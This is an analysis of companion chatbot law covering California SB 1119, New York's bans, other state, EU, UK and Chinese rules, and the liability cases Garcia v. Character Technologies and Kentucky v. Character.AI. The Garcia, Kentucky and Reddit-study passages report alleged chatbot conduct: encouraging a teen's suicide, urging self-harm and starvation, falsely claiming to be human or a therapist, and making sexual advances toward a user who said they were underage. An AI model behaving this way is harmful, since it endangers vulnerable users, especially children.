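GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text of the California bill. The bill puts the duties on whoever makes a companion chatbot available in the state, so an operator can't pass them to the developer of its model. The operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections for children. An operator that excludes minors must publish a description of its age checks but is exempt from most of the other duties.

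Most of those duties begin on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes older rules for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break and a duty to prevent sexually explicit images. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. Unless another law covers the gap, minors would lose those protections for six months.

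#### Risk assessment and default settings

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess and reduce the risks to children. These risks include foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why.

A "substantial modification" is any update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. Replacing the model behind Marek would probably count, even if nobody changed his description. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, so an operator shouldn't need to write one for every user-made character. The law doesn't specify how similar the chatbots must be, and characters on the same model, such as a gruff sailor and a jealous boyfriend, may behave very differently.

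Four default settings apply to minors:

- Persistent memory is off.
- Push notifications are off.
- A continuous session can last at most one hour.
- Total chatting time is at most two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. If no parent links an account, the defaults stay. Parents must also be able to block access completely for a child under 16.

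The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can reopen saved conversations if the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The operator can turn persistent memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safeguards. The operator can keep information it needs for a child's safety, whatever the child's age.

#### Prohibited conduct and parental notice

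Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of conduct towards minors. Besides encouraging self-harm and producing sexual material, these include:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship
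- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- praising the child excessively

The law doesn't ban emotional support. If a user described a bad day at school, Marek could probably reply, "That sounds rotten. What happened?" But "You don't need anyone else, I'm always here" would encourage reliance. Many replies fall between these, and a court would have to decide whether the operator took reasonable measures to prevent them.

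The authors' press release says the law requires operators to notify a parent when there is a credible, imminent threat of self-harm. The final text is weaker, because an operator can comply without telling a parent. It must either notify a parent whose account is linked, if this would not put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, or do both. However, if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

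#### Audits and the right to sue

An independent auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's first public release if that is later, and then every two years. An auditor must also check compliance before any update that the operator has assessed as riskier for children. The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause. The public gets only a high-level summary.

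Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Character.AI and Chai both earn far less than that, so the early audits will not cover the specialist companion services. They will apply to much larger companies, such as Meta and OpenAI, where their chatbots meet the definition. The exemption spares small companies an expensive audit, but size is a poor guide to risk, because a one-person site may have no safety staff.

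Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 Californian children could owe up to $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over prohibited conduct or failures in crisis support, default settings or notices. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can't sue merely because an operator skipped its risk assessment or audit.

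### A 15-year-old with three apps

Suppose Dani, a 15-year-old in Sacramento, uses three companion apps from three operators, all of which know her age and follow the law. Starting at 4 p.m., she chats for an hour on each app in turn, then repeats the cycle and stops at 10 p.m. She has chatted almost without a break for six hours, and every operator has kept to its limits. If one company owned all three apps, she would have had to stop after two hours.

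The law also doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session begins. An operator could let Dani close an app after an hour and start a new session a minute later, although that would defeat the purpose of the session limit.

Dani's mother has to link an account with each operator separately. If she links only the first and limits Dani to 30 minutes there, Dani's possible total falls from six hours to four and a half. If Dani mentions self-harm on that app, the other two operators won't know. If a fourth site lets Dani in because she ticked a box saying she is 18, she can chat there without any of these limits.

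The law could still help teenagers who use only one app. For those who use several, it would be better to count the hours on the device, since operators would otherwise have to share records of when each child was chatting. An operating system can already record the time spent in each app, although it would have more trouble distinguishing a companion website from other browsing.

### New York's list of unsafe features

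New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits twelve features that it lists as unsafe for minors, rather than limiting hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | One hour per session, two hours a day per operator | None |
| Memory | Off by default, with exceptions for safety and for older teenagers | No use of health or personal information from earlier sessions, or more than 12 hours old |
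| Relationships | No simulated romance or claim to a special bond | No suggestion of any personal or professional relationship |
| Parents' role | Can change the defaults | No power to lift the bans |
| Audits | Every two years, with small operators exempt until 2032 | None |
| Who can sue under the law | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Attorney general |
| Largest penalty | $15,000 per child per violation | $25,000 per violation |

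An operator can offer the prohibited features only to users it has checked and found to be adults. A user's own claim isn't enough. The operator must offer more than one age-check method, including at least one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information from the check immediately afterwards unless another law requires the operator to keep it.

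The bans cover much more than romance. One applies to output suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human, alive". Read literally, this would stop minors from talking to Marek at all, even in a harmless story about a storm. Other bans cover flattery, personal opinions and unsolicited questions about the user's feelings. The law also applies to general assistants, and it exempts research and technical tools only if they can't discuss anything else.

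ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that several categories are broad or undefined, and that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a teenager writes that she failed a maths test, a chatbot can presumably ask "Do you want to go over it?" But "How are you feeling about it?" may be either an unsolicited emotional question or a direct response to what she wrote.

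The memory ban could also interfere with crisis care. If a 15-year-old mentioned suicide on Monday, a good crisis protocol would have the chatbot check on her in the next session. New York's text bans using mental-health information from any previous session and, unlike California's, has no safety exception. The attorney general can issue regulations, and this is one of the first problems they should address.

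Broad terms are at least harder to design around. Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". His group helped develop the bill, according to a New York State Senate announcement, so his praise is not independent. Because violations carry penalties of up to $25,000 each, cautious operators will probably respond to unclear terms by excluding minors, while operators that never check ages may change nothing.

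### Privacy, lost support and time limits

An operator can't identify minors without also checking adults, so rules for children reduce everyone's privacy somewhat. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* cites a UK poll in which large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age to use social media and 19% to use a dating app. People may be even less willing to do so on a site that holds their romantic conversations. They also have some reason for distrust. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale.

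Supporters of SB 1119 reply that the device signal protects privacy because the operator receives only an age range. New York's deletion rule also limits the data that can leak. Both measures protect privacy when they work as intended, but a user who sends a selfie can't confirm that the age-checking company deleted it.

Age limits may also take away something teenagers value. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Reddit users described using a chatbot to practise telling a crush they liked him, try out pronouns and manage their mental health. Some wanted limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. The researchers used a language model to guess which posts came from teenagers, so they couldn't confirm anyone's age, and people who post about a restriction are more likely than others to be upset by it. Some users in the same collection gave up sleep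 and schoolwork, and one user's character kept making sexual advances after the user claimed to be underage.

Newsom made a similar objection in 2025 when he vetoed a stricter California bill, *AB 1064*. He called the harms abhorrent but didn't want to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". SB 1119 is meant to avoid this by letting operators admit minors under limits, and it explicitly allows chatbots to give them age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Still, operators may find it cheaper to exclude minors than to comply, and teenagers would then lose the support anyway.

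The evidence for a two-hour limit is weak. The main trials of chatbots and loneliness recruited adults and university students, and none randomly assigned a daily cap. The limit also doesn't restrict when teenagers use the app, so a 15-year-old could still chat from 1 to 3 a.m. on a school night. Blocking access overnight might protect sleep better, but nobody has tested that on companion apps either.

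Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote the law, argues that companion chatbots hold young people's attention at the expense of their relationships. The Senate committee concedes in its analysis that the full effects on children are unknown, but supporters can reasonably reply that waiting for proof would leave children exposed. A default that parents can change is also less restrictive than a ban. These arguments justify trying a limit more than they justify setting it at two hours.

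Operators could find out which limits help by randomly assigning teenagers, with their parents' consent, to a limit of two hours a day, one hour a day, or two hours a day with the app closed overnight. After three months, researchers would compare the groups' sleep, loneliness and time spent with friends. They would also ask about use of other apps, because a stricter limit could otherwise look successful only because the teenagers had gone somewhere else to chat.

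## Meeting legal duties to users of every age

Most child-protection rules in California and New York stop applying when a user turns 18. Other duties protect every user, mainly by requiring operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to respond when someone mentions suicide. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve US states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

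California's and Oregon's laws apply to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state, wherever the operator is based. A developer working alone in London could therefore owe duties in several states, each with its own definition of a companion.

### Does the law cover the product?

Some states define a companion by the relationship it can sustain, and others cover almost any simulated conversation.

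California's SB 243 covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Because this definition depends on what a system can do, Character.AI gains little under the law by calling itself a role-play service.

New York's definition is narrower. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, the operator must have designed the system to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. All three features are required. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses almost the same test.

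Colorado's law covers any AI system that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", whether or not a relationship is involved, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the same group.

The table applies three of these definitions to products that few people would call companions. The answers are interpretations of the definitions, and a court could disagree.

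| Product | California | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game character who can discuss only the game | Exempt | Not covered unless he does all three things | Exempt |
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Customer-service bot | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if it sticks to limited tasks |

Suppose a studio uses a language model to run Captain Marek, a character in its sailing game. California law exempts him only if he can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, or keep up a conversation about anything else unrelated to the game. Most language models will discuss all of these unless they are filtered, so the exemption depends on how well the studio's filter works. If a player tells Marek that her marriage is ending and he discusses it with her, the studio may have become an operator under that law.

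In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed a further condition in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Officials would consider whether the chatbot is the game's main or only component. A text adventure like AI Dungeon would have trouble meeting this condition because the conversation is the game.

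General assistants are the hardest to classify. One with persistent memory can probably meet some people's social needs, and California exempts productivity tools only if they are used for nothing else. New York instead excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. Under Colorado's draft, a tool is less likely to qualify for the business exemption if its interface is open to any consumer. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has asked Colorado to exclude general productivity tools, arguing that the law is mainly aimed at companion-style services.

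A bot that handles only customer service easily qualifies for the customer-service exemptions. An airline's bot that rebooks flights is exempt in all three states, but one that also asks a regular customer how she is coping since her divorce may not be.

Operators can also fall outside New York's three-part test by removing one of the three features. Dropping unprompted emotional questions is harder than it sounds, because a service with a public catalogue would have to stop every user-made character, on every model it runs, from asking questions like "Still angry with your sister?"

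### Lobbying over exemptions

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled Oregon's, but all except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots built into another service. This could have exempted Google and Meta, whose chatbots are part of products people already use.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The company didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role. The bills' similar wording suggests that somebody coordinated them, but it doesn't show who wrote them.

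Some exemption of this kind is defensible, because a writing aid inside an email program has little in common with Replika, and a law that treats them alike adds cost for little benefit. But this exemption depended on where the chatbot appeared, which is a very poor guide to how people use it. Meta's user-made characters, for example, are available inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

Colorado ended up with a better exemption. In May a Senate committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), which exempts a feature of another program only if it isn't designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. Features of social media platforms don't qualify. Hawaii seems to have dropped its exemption, since Tobey and colleagues list its law as the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow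 uses.

Under Colorado's draft rules, officials deciding whether a chatbot offers "emotional companionship" would consider whether users can give it a name, gender, avatar or backstory, whether it recalls past conversations, and whether its training encouraged flattery and constant validation or failed to address them. An operator that runs someone else's model may not know how the supplier trained it, so would have to test for flattery itself. The draft also gives weight to whether safeguards still work after a model update.

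### Telling users that they are talking to AI

All twelve laws require disclosure, but what an adult sees varies considerably. The table compares four states, using Colorado's August draft for the details.

| State | Notice to adults | If suicidal statements continue | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Nothing further specified | To the Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data |
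| New York | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | Nothing further specified | None |
| Oregon | Only if a reasonable person would think it human | "Additional intervention" | On a public website |
| Colorado | First use each day, then every three hours or always on screen, and whenever the user asks | Escalation for repeated or severe signs | To the attorney general |

In California, an app that clearly labels its characters as AI may not have to give adults a separate notice, but New York requires one regardless (New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). According to Tobey and colleagues, Washington's law goes furthest on a different point, requiring operators to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user. If someone there asks the character Marek whether he is real, answering "Flesh and blood, same as you" would be a problem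 even in the middle of a story.

Many users will never see a repeat reminder, since even a typical Chai session lasts only half of the three-hour interval. New York's text also doesn't define when one interaction ends and another begins. Someone who chats with Marek for two hours and then with a different character for two more may or may not get a reminder, depending on how the operator counts. Colorado's draft addresses this by counting an interaction as continuous across pauses, conversation threads and characters.

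Colorado would let operators keep a label permanently on screen instead of showing a notice every three hours. The label's text would have to be at least as large as the largest other text in the interface, so it would take up a lot of a phone screen. Some operators will probably prefer the notice for that reason alone.

#### Do reminders help?

There is little evidence for repeated reminders. None of the main trials of companions and loneliness randomly assigned reminders. Michal Luria points out that almost all users already know the character is artificial, so a fourth notice in a week probably tells them very little. Users may also stop reading the notices. NetChoice argued to Colorado that duplicate notices "train consumers to ignore notices altogether". It was writing about automated decisions on matters such as credit, but the same could easily happen with chatbots.

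A reminder could also distress the people most attached to a companion. Suppose a user has just told Marek that nobody else listens to her, and a box appears saying that she isn't talking to a human. She already knew that, and at that moment she may take the notice as confirmation that she is alone. This effect is plausible but hasn't been measured, so it doesn't justify dropping the notices, especially for children or for someone who has started to believe that the character is alive.

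The laws set a maximum interval between notices that the user is talking to an AI, so an operator can show one early, during a lull. That way, the notice won't interrupt a user who starts disclosing something personal two minutes before the deadline. The wording also matters. A notice such as "You're chatting with an AI. Is there someone you'd like to call?" at least suggests something the user can do.

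Any benefit of the required notice may come from the interruption rather than the information, because a pop-up gives the user a natural place to stop whatever its wording. To separate the two effects, an operator could show some adults the notice at the usual time and others the same notice with a suggestion to take a break, then compare how long they stay and how they feel the next day. Colorado lets operators choose between a permanent label and a pop-up, so an operator could also legally compare those two formats there.

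### Crisis duties and what operators must report

All twelve laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to help. Most make it a condition of offering the chatbot in the state. In New York, an operator without a protocol faces penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund (New York State's *Enforcement*, 2025). California and Oregon let injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

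Read literally, California's SB 243 could stop a chatbot from asking directly about suicidal thoughts, as a good crisis protocol would. It requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and operators must report how they prohibit a response "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, because the same law requires a referral when someone raises the subject. But a cautious operator might block the whole topic and send a phone number. Oregon's law avoids the problem by targeting content that *encourages* suicide or self-harm.

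Oregon also requires the companion to provide "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral. The operator must use clinical best practices and expertise to decide what that intervention is. The law doesn't specify a human reviewer, a deadline or a type of help. An operator would find it hard to defend showing the same helpline link again as additional intervention, and much easier to defend a safety plan written with clinicians or a switch to a model tested for crises.

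Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of risk. Colorado's draft counts signs that recur throughout a user's interactions, so an operator can't ignore those from earlier sessions.

From July 2027, operators in California must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. That number is hard to interpret on its own, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress, that detection has improved, or that the software is mistakenly flagging more harmless messages, such as song lyrics.

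Colorado's draft would also require operators to report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. If each of the 11,335 flags in the earlier detector example led to one referral, California would receive only that number, while Colorado would also learn that about 12% of the referrals were correct. Neither state would require a count of the people the detector missed, although Colorado would require the operator to describe how it finds and fixes such failures.

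Measuring that 12% will take work. The draft requires a validated method and lists examples such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Clinicians normally use these tools by asking a person set questions, and a chat log often won't contain the answers. An operator would probably need trained staff to judge a sample of conversations. California has a similar rule. (Tobey and colleagues single out Hawaii for requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but SB 243 uses the same phrase.)

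The draft also appears to contain a mistake. The first report must cover all of 2027 but is due by 1 July of that year. This should be one of the easier things to correct. Colorado scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

### Characters that pose as professionals

Several of the twelve laws forbid operators from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional, and Colorado's also covers doctors, dietitians and lawyers. At least eight other state laws deal only with mental-health chatbots.

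This matters most for services with user-made characters, where therapist characters are popular and have done badly in safety tests. Under Colorado's draft, officials would consider whether the operator had controls to block names containing words such as "therapist", "psychologist" or "doctor" where a reasonable user would think a licensed professional was providing the service.

A ban on those words would be simple to build, but it would block characters who are unlikely to fool anyone, such as "Doctor Pym, ship's surgeon, 1740". It would also miss a character called "Anna, here to help you heal", who might fool a user if she says she has treated depression for 20 years. The draft covers claims made in replies as well as names, so an operator also has to ask each character about its qualifications and read the answer. A small disclaimer at the bottom of the screen may not undo a false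 claim made in a reply.

### Federal law and pre-emption

An operator might hope that Congress will replace this patchwork with a single federal law (pre-emption), which the White House has been pushing for. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI laws through lawsuits and funding cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). In March 2026 the administration urged Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

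Companion chatbot laws have met less federal resistance than most state AI laws. The Trump administration pressed Tennessee to gut a bill on the most advanced AI models but let states go ahead with companion rules that protect children, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Because those rules protect children, this gives less assurance that states can also impose duties to adult users.

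In April, Senators Ted Cruz (Republican) and Brian Schatz (Democrat) proposed the CHATBOT Act, which would make AI companies build "family accounts" so that parents can control their children's use (Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). By June, Fortune (2026) described Congress as stalled while the states continued to act. Colorado's governor had signed its law in May, and California and New York have since added their child-protection laws.

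An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so operators have to comply with a state's law unless Congress or a court removes it. The cheapest approach for a small operator is probably to build one version that meets the strictest common duties: a daily notice, reminders counted across characters, a crisis protocol with a second stage, and no false claims of being human or licensed. Tracking where every user lives instead would cost money and create another sensitive record.

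### Rules outside the United States

Regulators elsewhere often reach companion chatbots through laws written for something broader.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the American disclosure rules. Since August 2026, providers of systems that talk to people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, where this materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A teaser that keeps a user chatting for another 80 seconds would be unlikely to meet this high threshold, even though thousands of them might make people lose a lot of sleep. The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act, which concerns manipulative and addictive design, would be a more natural place to deal with them.

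Italy has applied existing privacy law to companion chatbots. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing the data and had no working age checks. An operator can therefore lose a national market over its privacy practices even if its product meets no legal definition of a companion chatbot.

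In Britain, whether the Online Safety Act covers a companion chatbot depends on how the product works. As passed in 2023, the Act applies mainly to services where users can encounter one another's content, to search engines and to pornography. A public catalogue of user-made characters fits the first category, but a private app whose operator wrote its only character may fit none, although its users could be just as attached. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, which would narrow the gap but wouldn't address emotional dependence.

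China has tried to regulate dependence directly. Draft rules that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would bar providers of human-like services from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, intervene in extreme cases, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to let users leave easily, which most American laws don't require for adults. Oregon bars guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye, but only for users the operator has reason to believe are minors. China's assessments would reduce privacy, since an operator can't assess everyone's emotional state without analysing everyone's conversations.

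In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protect children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The regulator can use such notices to get information that an outside inspector can't, such as how many moderators a company employs or whether it tested a model before release. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 required age checks on chatbots capable of producing sexual content or encouraging self-harm.

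## Establishing who is liable for harm

A regulator can often penalise an operator without showing that anyone was harmed, but an injured user, or the family of one who died, usually has to prove that a particular company did something wrong and that this caused the harm. American claimants have so far relied mainly on long-standing law on product liability, negligence and deception, because most companion chatbot laws are too new to cover the injuries that have reached court.

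### Four routes to compensation

The details differ between states, but a claimant usually has to prove the following.

| Route | Design | Foreseeability | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective product | The app counts as a product, and its design made it unreasonably dangerous | Matters less, since even a careful company can be liable | The defect led to the injury |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care | The company created a foreseeable risk that it could control | The carelessness led to the injury |
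| Failure to warn | The app carried a risk without an adequate warning | The company knew or should have known of the risk | A proper warning would have prevented the injury |
| Deceptive practice | Relevant only if the design itself misleads people | The company's claim was likely to mislead; nobody had to foresee an injury | The deception led to an actual loss |

An operator that tested Captain Marek thoroughly might therefore defeat a negligence claim and still lose a defective-product claim. Sam Geisler, a partner at a US law firm, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the law should treat companion chatbots as products. He said their intended use is long, intimate conversation and the foreseeable harm is "the psychological destabilisation of a user". He wants session limits and reminders to take a break. A claimant could argue that these features were a safer design the company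 chose not to use, though the evidence that they work is limited.

Cause is probably the hardest part to prove. A claimant normally has to show that the company's conduct more likely than not led to the injury, and statistics help only if the effect is large. If heavy use multiplies the risk of self-harm by r, the share of cases among heavy users that the use accounts for is:

(r − 1) ÷ r

If heavy use of a chatbot raised the risk of self-harm by 30%, it would account for only 23% of self-harm cases among heavy users. It would account for more than half only if it more than doubled the risk. The main trials of chatbots measured loneliness and social contact, not self-harm, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how much heavy use raises that risk. Claimants therefore have to rely on evidence about the individual, especially the chat logs, which the operator holds.

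### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) ruled on such a request, so the events it describes are Garcia's allegations, which no court has tested.

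She alleged that Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In his last conversation, Sewell asked a character what it would think if he came home right then, and it encouraged him to.

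In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims continue. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother wasn't present.

#### Is the app a product?

Character.AI argued that it provided a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. The judge decided that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaints about the design included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms.

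This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder with a character that begs the user to stay. The company would describe the begging as dialogue, while a claimant would attribute it to how the company trained the model.

The judge also allowed the claims of negligence, failure to warn and deception to proceed. She found that releasing the app could create a duty of care, because the company allegedly knew the risks and could control them. Garcia supported the failure-to-warn claim by alleging that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. The deception claim covered characters that insisted they were real people and others that posed as therapists. But Garcia hadn't specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapists were licensed, so this claim depended on his believing that the characters were real.

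#### Is its output protected speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Courts have often dismissed claims that a film, song or game led someone to violence or suicide, as the think tank AEI notes in *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*. The judge accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had compared the output with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech.

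*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis "cursory". That criticism has some merit. The judge relied on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides which posts to remove, and moderating posts is quite different from writing dialogue. Readers can also get ideas from a story no matter who or what wrote it. But no employee chose or read the sentences that reached Sewell, so the case also differs from one against a novelist.

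Even if a chatbot's output counts as speech, that wouldn't necessarily protect everything its operator does. A court could still require the operator to provide a working report button without deciding what Marek may say.

#### Google as a supplier

Garcia's claims against Google matter most to model suppliers. Under the Florida law the judge applied, a component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into a product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

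The judge allowed Garcia's claim to continue because she alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and essential computing. The judge wrote that it would not be enough if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the court also refused to dismiss a claim that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. The plaintiff cited Google's internal research on the dangers of its own chatbot model, LaMDA, and cloud services tailored to Character.AI. Ordinary services available to everyone would not have counted as substantial help.

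Google disputed all of this. A spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

#### What the settlement left open

On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The parties didn't disclose the terms.

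A company can settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so the settlement isn't evidence of fault. No judge or jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, whether its output was speech, or whether Google supplied a component. Other judges can adopt the reasoning in the May 2025 ruling but don't have to. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and the defendants had no automatic right to appeal it immediately.

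AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. The ruling in that case supports only the narrower conclusion that such claims can survive an early attempt to dismiss them. Litigants still dispute the free-speech defence. In October 2026, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was arguing that it couldn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

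### Enforcement cases and inquiries

Regulators and prosecutors have made many allegations against companion operators but few findings.

| Case | Allegation or concern | Finding | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky v. Character.AI | Misled families about safety; exploited children's data | None | No ruling reported |
| Multistate investigation of Character.AI | Consumer protection and privacy | "Potential" violations | States have reserved their rights |
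| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Effects on children | No published findings apparent | Unclear |
| Italy v. Luka (Replika) | Unlawful data use; no working age checks | Regulator upheld both | €5 million fine in 2025 |

#### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the Garcia settlement filing. The suit was the first by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

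The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has five counts: unfair and deceptive practices, exploitation of children's data, breach of a new data-protection law, privacy violations and unjust enrichment. In the deception count, the Attorney General compares the company's promises with its product. In early 2024, Character.AI stated on its website that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". A year earlier, Shazeer had said it would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". The website statement is probably easier to challenge, because no language model could reliably meet that standard, whereas a court might dismiss Shazeer's remark as a founder's optimism.

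Coleman filed an unredacted version of the complaint in October. It quotes alleged 2025 chats about self-harm and starvation, but Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that it is unclear how those chats came about. A March 2025 email included as an exhibit may matter more to the question of what the company knew. In it, a user told the help centre that a character had become aggressive and urged them to kill themselves. The complaint alleges that the user received an automated message promising to look into it. If so, the company had notice of the problem by then, though this doesn't show what staff did next.

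Kentucky wants an injunction, the company's profits from the alleged conduct and $2,000 for each wilful violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. Coleman says that thousands of Kentuckians under 18 use the service (WKMS (2026)). If the court counted one violation for each of 5,000 children, for example, the penalty would be $10 million, or nearly two months of the company's revenue at its August 2026 rate.

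Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no court ruling and no answer from the company by 7 December. Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't necessarily end Kentucky's case. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits, but a state can usually continue an enforcement case, although it can't collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy process. The founders are separate defendants, so the claims against them could be worth more than those against the company.

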